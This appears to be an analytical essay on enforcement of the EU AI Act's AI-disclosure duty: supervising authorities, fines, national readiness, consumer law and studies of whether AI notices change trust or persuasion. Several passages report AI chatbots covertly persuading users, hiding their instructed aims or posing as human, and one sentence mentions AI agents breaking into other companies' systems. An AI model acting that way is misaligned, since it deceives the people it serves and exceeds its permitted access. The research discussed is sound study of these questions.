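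The Digital Omnibus redefined which AI systems the AI Office supervises. Under the official text, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Office alone supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose model if the same company or corporate group developed both the model and the system. It also supervises AI systems that are, or are part of, a "very large" online platform or search engine, which the Commission designates under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms.

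The reference to company groups is new. Under the earlier wording, a company could have argued that a chatbot developed by its subsidiary was outside the AI Office's supervision.

National authorities remain responsible for some AI systems even when the same developer made both the system and its model. These are AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices; AI used in critical infrastructure or the administration of justice; and some systems that police forces, border authorities and financial institutions provide.

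The AI Office supervises the providers of the systems it oversees, but it supervises deployers only if they are also the provider or belong to the same group as the provider. It will therefore rarely deal with the notice for emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, which deployers must give.

### A famous chatbot, a bank's bot and a shop's camera

The AI Office supervises ChatGPT's AI notice because OpenAI makes both ChatGPT and the model behind it. The AI Office now has a second ground for doing so, because the Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, as Uuk reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026).

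That designation also brings in the Commission's DSA team. According to the Omnibus's recitals, the assessment of such a system should start with the risk assessments and audits that the DSA requires, although the AI Office can still investigate. Under the recitals, officials may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. That limit matters little for an AI notice, because any official can check the notice by opening the app.

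A bank that builds a customer service bot on another company's model is the bot's provider. Because the model and the bot have different developers, a national authority is responsible, and in Germany this authority may be a financial supervisor. The Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), the German law that implements the AI Act, assigns AI directly connected with regulated financial activities to the authorities that supervise those activities. Helping customers apply for loans probably meets that condition, but giving branch opening hours may not be enough on its own, and many bots do both.

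It is less clear which authority is responsible if the bank also lets its bot answer messages on a very large social network. The AI Office is responsible for systems "integrated into" such a platform. That clearly covers an assistant that the network builds into its own app, but a bank that only uses the network to send messages through its bot is more like any other business customer. The bot therefore probably stays under the national authority.

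The third case is a shop that uses a camera to estimate its customers' ages. The shop is the deployer and must give the exposure notice, so a national authority supervises it, even if the camera's maker also trained the general-purpose model inside, because the shop and the maker are not part of the same group. The data protection authority can also examine the camera under the GDPR.

### How a case starts

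An authority can open a case on its own initiative or after a complaint. Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to believe that the Act has been broken can complain, whether or not the breach affected them. A competitor or a consumer association could complain, as could the researchers from Turku if they found today that a Finnish health authority's AI chatbot had no notice. The European Commission's page *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* describes complaints as an essential contribution to enforcement.

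A user can easily support a complaint about a chatbot with a screenshot of its first message. A customer who suspects that a shop's camera estimates ages may have no such evidence, but the authority can ask the shop which software it runs.

Complainants may not know who made the model behind a chatbot, so they may write to the wrong authority. If a national authority has good reason to suspect a breach by a company that the AI Office supervises, it can ask the Office to assess the matter. The Office must reply within four months, saying whether it will use its powers and, if not, why. It has no fixed deadline for finishing an investigation. Article 85 does not give complainants a right to compensation.

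### What an authority can order

The European Commission says national authorities can monitor systems remotely, demand documents, require corrective measures and impose penalties. For most breaches of Article 50, the corrective measure would be simple. An authority could order the provider of an insurer's phone bot to change the greeting, or tell a shop that uses age estimation to put up a sign or switch the system off.

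The Omnibus sets out the AI Office's powers in more detail. A company may ignore a "simple request" for information from the Office, but if it answers, the answer must be correct. If the Office makes the request by formal decision, the company must answer. The Office can also order a company to explain its AI system and give access to it, or to keep relevant data. Its inspectors may enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, although they need a judge's permission where national law requires it.

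If the Office has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, it can open an investigation, and must then notify the company. The company can offer commitments, for example to show "You are chatting with an AI" beside the input box in every EU language. The Office can make these commitments binding and close the case, but may reopen it if the company breaks them.

The Office must send the company its preliminary findings before it decides there has been a breach. It can then order the company to make changes within a reasonable period, impose a fine, or both. It must publish the decision with the company's name and any penalty, which a well-known company might fear more than a small fine. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine.

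The Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover on a company that refuses to comply. For a company with an annual turnover of €2 billion, the limit is about €274,000 a day. Adding a missing notice takes little time, so daily penalties are more likely to matter when a company refuses to give information or disputes that it needs a notice.

### How high a fine can be

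A company that breaches Article 50 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover for the previous financial year, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), including start-ups, the limit is the lower of the two figures. The Omnibus extended the SME rule to "small mid-caps", companies that have recently outgrown the SME category or are only somewhat larger.

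| Offender | 3% of turnover | Rule | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large company, turnover €2 billion | €60 million | Higher figure | €60 million |
| Large company, turnover €200 million | €6 million | Higher figure | €15 million |
| Small mid-cap, turnover €100 million | €3 million | Lower figure | €3 million |
| Small company, turnover €4 million | €120,000 | Lower figure | €120,000 |
| EU institution, body or agency | Not applicable | Separate limit | €750,000 |

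Without the SME rule, the small company could face a fine of €15 million, almost four times its annual turnover. The Omnibus reduced the small mid-cap's maximum fine from €15 million to €3 million. For large companies, the percentage sets the limit only when turnover is above €500 million, because 3% of €500 million is €15 million.

These amounts are maximums, and an authority does not have to impose a fine. The European Commission tells authorities to consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, what consequences it had, whether the company acted deliberately and how well it cooperated. They must also consider whether a smaller company could survive the fine.

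If a software update removes a chatbot's AI label for a weekend and the provider restores it on Monday, a warning would probably be enough. A company that instructs its chatbot to tell customers it is human, and keeps this up for a year, should expect a much higher fine, even if adding the notice would have cost both companies the same.

The Act lets each member state decide how far authorities can fine its public bodies, so in some countries a council may face no fine for a missing notice on its website. An authority could still order the council to add the notice.

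### Which countries are ready

The Act sets the maximum fines, but member states must adopt their own penalty rules and appoint the authorities that apply them. The AI Office's power to fine comes directly from the Act, so a national parliament that is slow to adopt its rules could delay a fine for the bank, but not for OpenAI.

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to appoint their authorities, and most missed the deadline. In March 2026, the European Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 countries, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). That count is a poor measure of readiness because it includes three countries, among them Spain, whose appointments the Commission marked as awaiting final adoption, and leaves out Denmark, where a law appointing the authorities had been in force since August 2025.

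The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that runs a website on the Act, counted again on 17 June 2026 and found that nine countries had appointed both required types of authority, those that supervise the market and those that approve testing bodies. Another 12 had appointed one type or were still preparing appointments. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had appointed neither.

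The table shows the position in six countries. The German entry is from July 2026, and the others are from the institute's June survey.

| Country | Main authorities for AI systems | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator | Law in force since 29 July 2026 |
| Ireland | 15 existing bodies | Appointed in 2025, with a central AI office planned for August 2026 |
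| Italy | National Cybersecurity Agency | Law in force since October 2025 |
| Spain | Spanish Artificial Intelligence Supervisory Agency, with sectoral bodies | Agency created in 2023, but the wider law was still a draft |
| Netherlands | Ten sectoral authorities | Proposed in a draft law of April 2026 |
| France | Several existing authorities, coordinated by the consumer protection directorate | Proposed in draft legislation |

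Only four days before Article 50 began to apply, the Bundesnetzagentur (2026) announced that it was now Germany's market surveillance authority, contact point and complaints office for the Act. Ireland appointed its authorities much earlier, in September 2025, and its government then presented the country as one of the few that were fully ready, Euronews (2025) reported. But a customer in Ireland may have to work out which of 15 bodies is responsible for a chatbot.

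By September 2026, enforcement arrangements were further along. Cabas Arráiz (2026), in *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?*, identified 41 market surveillance authorities in the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Among EU countries, the article names only Bulgaria as still lacking a defined structure.

Some of this improvement may come from a different way of counting. Cabas Arráiz included authorities that did not yet appear in the Commission's databases, and 12 of the 72 records in the full database had no primary source, such as a law or decree. The article also describes the Netherlands as having one central authority, although the Dutch draft law divides the work among ten. Some of the 41 authorities may therefore be unable to act on a complaint yet.

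Neither survey tracks penalty rules, so they don't show where an authority can already impose a fine. A country may have appointed an authority without giving it all the powers it needs. Article 50 still binds companies there, and the Commission can take legal action against governments that fail to appoint authorities, but that does not help a customer who wants someone to deal with a complaint now.

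### Enforcement up to December 2026

By early December 2026, four months after the duties began to apply, no investigation, order or fine under Article 50(1) or 50(3) had been widely reported. National authorities may still have received complaints or contacted companies without announcing it.

The first enforcement steps to attract attention concerned other parts of the Act. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reported that the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 companies on 1 September. The requests covered safety, security and copyright, not whether chatbots tell people that they are AI. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified incidents at AI laboratories as the first test.

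Limited staff may be one reason notices have received less attention. Uuk summarises a *New York Times* article that reported staffing and budget problems at the AI Office, whose safety unit had about 40 people. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said that enforcement was not at the level he would like. The article and Voss's comment were mainly about dangerous models, after AI agents had broken into other companies' systems that summer. The office is unlikely to investigate missing notices before cases like these.

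The AI Office has also described "technical compliance dialogues" with companies as its preferred first tool for supervising general-purpose models, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The Omnibus provides for a similar dialogue with the makers of AI systems before the Office requires changes. A provider that adds a missing notice after such a dialogue might never appear in any public record.

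On the other hand, missing AI notices are among the easiest breaches to investigate. An official could open 50 chatbots in a day and record their first messages, whereas testing the safety of a large model takes experts and computing power. National authorities do not supervise those models, so they have more reason to begin with AI notices.

### When consumer law requires more

National consumer authorities can act under consumer law without relying on the AI Act. The 2005 unfair practices directive bans businesses from misleading consumers about the main characteristics of a product or service, including by leaving information out. The Consumer Rights Directive requires traders to explain those characteristics clearly before a consumer is bound by a contract. The European Commission says AI may be one of these characteristics when a service is "AI-driven", as with a subscription chatbot,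 a companion app or virtual coaching.

These duties apply even where the AI is obvious, and traders must meet them before the AI notice is due. Suppose an app advertises "Train with Emma, your personal coach, for €15 a month", and Emma is an AI. The provider may comply with Article 50(1) by saying so in the first chat message, but a customer who has already paid learns it too late. The trader should say on the sales page that Emma is an AI.

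The shoe shop, by contrast, probably does not have to mention its support bot before a sale, because the bot is not a main characteristic of the shoes. The shop could still mislead customers if it advertised that "our own staff answer every question" and then let the bot answer them.

These rules also apply to traders that Article 50(1) does not cover, such as a shop that deploys a chatbot it did not develop. If the shop deletes the vendor's AI label and gives the bot an employee's photograph, a consumer authority may be able to act against the shop without deciding whether the vendor made the label too easy to remove. The authority would have to show that the deception was likely to affect a consumer's decision, such as whether to buy something or make a complaint, whereas the absence of a required notice is enough under Article 50(1).

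However, consumer law protects fewer people than Article 50(1) because it does not cover professionals such as a doctor who uses a diagnostic chatbot at work.

### Reaching a human, and the Digital Fairness Act

An AI notice does not entitle customers to speak to a human. However, Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, explains that EU law already requires traders to let consumers contact them directly, quickly and effectively. A chatbot cannot replace the required postal address, telephone number and email address, and the trader remains responsible for what its chatbot tells consumers.

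Consumers have no general right to demand a human during a chat. According to Inside Privacy, the Commission identified this gap when it reviewed consumer law in preparation for a Digital Fairness Act. Customers of financial services have stronger rights, because EU rules on consumer credit and distance selling guarantee them human intervention when they deal with automated systems. A customer who learns that a bank's chatbot is an AI may therefore be able to insist on speaking to an employee about a loan.

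The Digital Fairness Act could extend this right to other sectors. Inside Privacy said the Commission planned to propose the act in the third quarter of 2026, but that it was unclear whether the proposal would address the gap. The European Parliament and the Council must agree to any proposal before it becomes law, so companies do not yet have duties under it.

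## Whether telling people it is AI achieves the law's aims

The AI notice is meant to prevent deception, and the European Commission also hopes that it will help people trust AI to the right degree. The case for the notice as a way of achieving both rests on four claims:

- Without a notice, many people would think they were dealing with a human.
- People notice the notice and understand it.
- Once they know, they change how far they trust the system, rely on it or agree with it.
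- The benefit is worth what the notice costs companies and users.

The Turing-test experiments support the claim that people mistake AI for humans, at least when they can judge only from the conversation. The evidence for the other claims is mixed, and it is weakest for the claim that people respond differently when they know they are dealing with AI.

### Noticing, understanding and believing

A prominent notice is hard to miss in a short conversation. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) asked 1,500 UK adults to discuss a policy with a chatbot that was trying to persuade them. One group saw the EU's "AI-generated" label on a card before the chat and on a banner throughout it. Afterwards, 97.8% of this group correctly recalled the label.

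That figure may overstate how many people noticed the label. In the group that saw no label, 29.5% also remembered one, so some people in the labelled group may have relied on what they knew about chatbots in general.

People are more likely to miss a label when they are busy with something else. In *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of people reading news articles, some of which carried a statement about the use of AI. Although the researchers told the 40 participants to read the statement first, six said they had not noticed or read it in at least one session. The participants were staff and students at a research institute, and customers asking a chatbot for help with a broken boiler may pay less attention.

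*Signals of Provenance* (2025), a study of AI labels on online media, found that blind and low-vision participants often missed single-line labels, partly because their screen readers could not give them enough context. A provider that tests its notice only on sighted users could therefore overestimate how well it works.

People who notice an AI label may not understand it. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a paper on labelling by social media platforms, cites research showing that users are confused about what AI labels mean. A one-line label may also leave readers with questions. Prajod and colleagues found that readers who saw a one-line label looked at the page longer and moved their eyes around it more than readers who saw a detailed label or none. The notice "You are chatting with an AI" is clearer than a label on an article, because it does not leave people wondering how much of the work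 a human did.

Most people believe the labels they see. Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, told some participants that an AI had written a message and others that a human expert had, and 94.6% of participants across both groups believed the label. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), labels that were sometimes wrong affected how participants evaluated pictures of faces, but the researchers found no clear sign that participants could detect the true source. A company could therefore mislead people as easily by labelling an employee as AI as by labelling a chatbot as human.

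### Banner blindness

Tech Policy Press' *AI disclosure labels risk becoming digital background noise* argues that people will stop noticing AI labels once they become common, as happened with banner ads. This is plausible, but it is a prediction. The experiments by Prajod and colleagues and by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr were too short to show how people respond after a year of daily notices. Participants in the first read eight labelled articles in one sitting, and those in the second exchanged at most six rounds of messages with the chatbot.

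Banner blindness is also a bigger problem at help desks where an employee sometimes takes over from the chatbot. Someone who ignores the label in an app that only offers an AI still knows what she is talking to, but at such a help desk she could miss the moment when the AI returns. The notice should therefore change visibly when the speaker changes, for example by appearing as a new message in the chat.

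### Does knowing make people harder to persuade?

The notice made almost no difference to how far Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot moved people's opinions. On a 100-point scale, support for the chatbot's position rose by 12.6 points without the notice and by 13.1 points with it. The researchers could rule out the notice changing the chatbot's influence by more than 3.7 points in either direction. The notice also had practically no effect on how warmly people felt towards the chatbot or how manipulative they found it.

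The most likely explanation is that participants learned nothing new from the label. In every group, including the one that saw no label, 98% to 99% said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot. The experiment is therefore good evidence about labelling an obvious chatbot, but it cannot show how a notice affects people who would otherwise think they were talking to a human.

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a human and others to an AI. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. Tomaino's explanation is that people see little point in arguing with a machine that they think cannot change its mind.

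Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* reports similar results for written messages. People were more open to an opposing view, and less hostile towards those who held it, when they thought an AI had written the message. That may be welcome between political opponents, but if a fraudster is using the AI, a regulator would want people to be less open to what it writes.

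Some experiments have not found this increase. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite a study of conspiracy beliefs by Boissin and colleagues (2025), in which an AI was about as persuasive whether people thought it was an AI or a human. Gallegos and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies, which moved their views by 9.74 percentage points on average. The messages were about as persuasive with an AI label, a human expert label or no label, with no significant differences.

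Some older research gave more support for labels. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as written by an AI. But people can call an argument weak and still move towards its conclusion. The newer experiments measured how opinions changed, which is a better test of whether a label protects anyone.

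*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI moved people's opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters did. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was an AI. They also did not ask participants whether they thought it was, because most people took part several times and the question could have affected later conversations. The study therefore does not show whether a notice would have helped.

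Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, assigned 3,160 people to use a chatbot in different ways. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 21 points.

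Participants in both groups were using a chatbot and presumably knew it, so that knowledge cannot explain the difference between the groups, and the small effect of covert persuasion should not be credited to it. That knowledge also did not prevent a shift of 21 points. Velez and colleagues did not test an AI notice or compare chatbot users with people who thought they were talking to a human.

### Less trust is not better trust

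The Commission wants calibrated trust, so a notice that merely lowered trust could make matters worse for a chatbot that gives good advice.

Labels seem to lower trust slightly. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), people rated labelled content 0.163 points less accurate on a five-point scale, about 4% of its range. The difference shrank when the researchers first drew people's attention to generative AI, which suggests labels may matter less as the technology becomes familiar.

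This small loss of trust may also affect accurate content. *Drowning in AI Slop* cites studies in which AI labels reduced belief in true claims or increased belief in misleading AI content that had no label. A patient might similarly doubt a hospital chatbot's correct advice and then follow bad advice from an unlabelled post.

People would need to recognise which answers are wrong to calibrate their trust. Hackenburg and colleagues checked the factual claims made in their experiments and found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether people felt their conversation partner had lied or made things up. An AI notice would not have shown them which claims to doubt.

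There is less evidence about whether people act on AI advice. In one experiment described in the 2024 survey, learning that an AI had written some advice made people think the source was less competent but did not change whether they intended to use the advice. If that result is typical, asking users how much they trust a chatbot is a poor way to tell whether they rely on it too much.

### What a notice does to sales

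The best-known evidence that disclosure can reduce sales is a field experiment by Luo, Tong, Fang and Qu (2019), *Machines vs. Humans*. More than 6,200 customers received a sales call from either a chatbot or a human. Chatbots that did not say they were chatbots sold as much as proficient employees and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot disclosed what it was at the start of the call, purchases fell by almost 80%.

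Luo and colleagues found that customers were curt with bots that disclosed they were AI and thought them less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although they were just as competent as the undisclosed bots. Disclosing later in the call reduced the loss of sales, but a company in the EU cannot delay disclosure in this way because Article 50(5) requires the notice by the first interaction.

The experiment now has little value as a forecast. Its bots made highly structured calls, and many customers in 2019 had little experience of talking to AI. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment seven years later, the AI label did not make people colder towards the chatbot or more critical of the campaign behind it.

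However, participants in the newer experiment had to exchange at least two rounds of messages, while customers who receive a sales call can hang up. The notice may deter people from starting a conversation with a bot, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that they could not measure this. *Drowning in AI Slop* cites recent studies in which people engaged less with social media content that carried an AI label. A company that depends on cold calls therefore still has reason to expect some loss.

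Not every lost sale counts against the notice. If a customer would buy a loan only because she thinks a human adviser has considered her situation, there is good reason to let that sale fail. But if she hangs up out of prejudice when the bot's offer is as good as an employee's, the notice has left her worse off. Luo and colleagues' results suggest that both can happen, since customers undervalued competent bots.

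The remaining burden is small for most businesses. Adding a sentence to a chat window takes little work, and a customer who wants to know when her parcel will arrive is unlikely to leave because an AI is answering.

### Reminders for lonely users

Repeated notices may also harm some users of AI companions. Someone who talks to a companion every night because nobody else will listen usually knows that it is software. If she writes that she cannot cope and the app replies that it is not human, she may take this as a rejection and feel even more alone. She may also close the app before it could persuade her to call a helpline.

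But Alex Bores argues for New York's reminders on the grounds that they interrupt a growing attachment. If the attachment keeps a lonely user away from friends or a doctor, leaving it alone may do more harm than the reminder, even if the reminder hurts.

This reply is right only if reminders weaken the attachment, and the little evidence available does not suggest that they do. The banner in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment stayed on the screen throughout the chat, much like a continuous reminder. Any effect on how warmly people felt towards the chatbot was smaller than about five points on a 100-point scale. But the participants were discussing policy for a few minutes with a chatbot that was new to them, so we can infer little from the result about someone who has confided in a companion chatbot for a year.

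These experiments do not show that reminders harm people in distress either, which weakens the objection, because the participants were reading news, choosing products or discussing politics. Until researchers test reminders on users of companion chatbots, a law that prescribes one sentence at fixed intervals could help those users or harm them.

Providers can reduce the risk by wording the notice with care. "Reminder: you are talking to an AI" is a poor answer to a user in despair. A better answer would be "I'm an AI, so I can't be there with you. Is there someone you could call tonight?" This gives the same information and also directs the user towards help.

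### What the notice leaves out

The strongest criticism of the AI notice is that people learn they are talking to an AI, but not whose interests the AI serves or how reliable it is. A customer who knows that an insurer's assistant is an AI may still not know that the insurer has told it to recommend the most expensive policy.

Users of the social network X can ask the chatbot Grok to explain a post. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) reproduced this feature with posts about abortion. Grok supported posts against abortion more often than posts in favour of abortion rights, and the researchers traced the difference to one of X's instructions to the chatbot. Users know that Grok is an AI, but this does not tell them about the instruction.

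Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested a notice that would address the criticism. A third group saw the same AI label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim. In this group, opinions moved by 6.3 points, about half as far as in the other two groups. People also argued back more and thought worse of the campaign behind the chatbot.

A less specific warning can also work. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some participants that language models can have instructions to persuade and may present information selectively. This warning reduced the change in political opinions by 48%. Also telling participants which side the AI would take gave no significant further protection. The benefit was only about two points on a 100-point scale, because the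 AI had not changed opinions much even without the warning. The warning did not significantly reduce general trust in generative AI.

Warnings about an AI's motives have not always worked. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had an AI argue with people who believed in conspiracy theories. Telling them beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds did not detectably weaken its effect. The researchers chose group sizes large enough to detect a halving of the effect, so they could have missed a smaller reduction.

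In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), people chose an e-book with a chatbot's help. When the chatbot had instructions to promote certain books, 61.2% of participants chose one of them. With a warning and "Sponsored" labels, 55.5% did, but the difference was not statistically significant. When people used an ordinary search page that listed promoted books near the top, 22.4% chose one.

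| Study | Participants | What people learned | Effect on the AI's influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues | 1,601 | An AI wrote the message | No significant change |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | 1,500 | They were dealing with an AI | Practically none |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The same 1,500 | Also its aim and instructions | About half as large |
| Orchinik and Rand | 3,208 | AI can have instructions to persuade and may be selective | 48% smaller |
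| Costello and colleagues | 1,290 in the relevant experiment | The AI would try to change their minds | No detectable change |
| Salvi and colleagues | 2,012 across two experiments | The chatbot would promote products, which carried labels | No significant change |

A warning may make people discount one-sided arguments on questions of opinion without making them ignore good evidence, which would explain most of these results. Costello and colleagues' AI lost much of its effect only when they told it to argue without facts. The book experiment may differ because people had little reason to resist a book that sounded enjoyable, even if somebody had paid to promote it. This explanation is tentative because the experiments used different models and subjects.

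The results still suggest that, if lawmakers aimed to protect people from persuasion, disclosing whom a chatbot acts for would be more useful than disclosing that it is AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point to the EU's rules on political advertising, which require advertisements to name their sponsors, as a better model. The Commission goes some way towards this by asking that AI agents disclose whom they act for, although Article 50(1) does not clearly support that request.

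A duty to disclose motives would be harder to enforce than the AI notice. An official can see whether a chatbot says it is an AI, but would need to see its instructions to check whether its stated aims are accurate. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit. Orchinik and Rand's general warning avoids part of the problem, because it does not depend on a dishonest company disclosing what it has told its chatbot to do.

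Such a requirement would also disadvantage honest persuaders. A health authority that uses a chatbot to encourage vaccination would have to announce that aim, and participants in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study judged the organisation behind the chatbot more harshly once they knew. The conspiracy experiment suggests that an authority with good evidence might still be persuasive.

### A right not to be deceived

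A defender of Article 50(1) can accept all this and reply that the notice also protects people's right not to be deceived about whether they are talking to a human. On this view, the notice is worth having even if it doesn't change their decisions. The Act's history supports this reading. Vesala and colleagues point out that the duty also puts into practice the ethical principles that an EU expert group had set out for trustworthy AI.

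Suppose a widower phones an insurer about his wife's policy, and an AI voice called Tom offers him condolences. The insurer handles the claim correctly, and the widower would have made the same claim if he had known that Tom was an AI. He loses no money, but when he later learns the truth, he can reasonably feel that the insurer made a fool of him. A study that measured only decisions would find no harm here.

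People also seem to care about this kind of information. *Drowning in AI Slop* reports that users generally value AI labels and would like to see them on all AI-generated content on social media. Even the lost sales in Luo and colleagues' experiment can be used to defend the rule, because they show that many customers cared whether a human was calling. A seller who hides a fact because customers would act on it cannot easily argue that it does not concern them.

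However, the right gives no reason to notify people who already know, such as nearly all the participants in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. This fits the Act's exception for obvious cases. It also means that the right cannot justify hourly reminders to someone who has not forgotten that her companion is an AI, so those reminders need to be justified by evidence that they protect her.

The right not to be deceived also covers more than whether a chatbot is AI, which is the fact Article 50(1) requires providers to disclose. The chatbot in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment had instructions to hide that it was trying to persuade people. Participants who saw only the AI label knew they were talking to a machine but were still deceived about its purpose. Anyone who defends the notice as protection against deception should therefore also object when a labelled chatbot conceals whom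 it works for.
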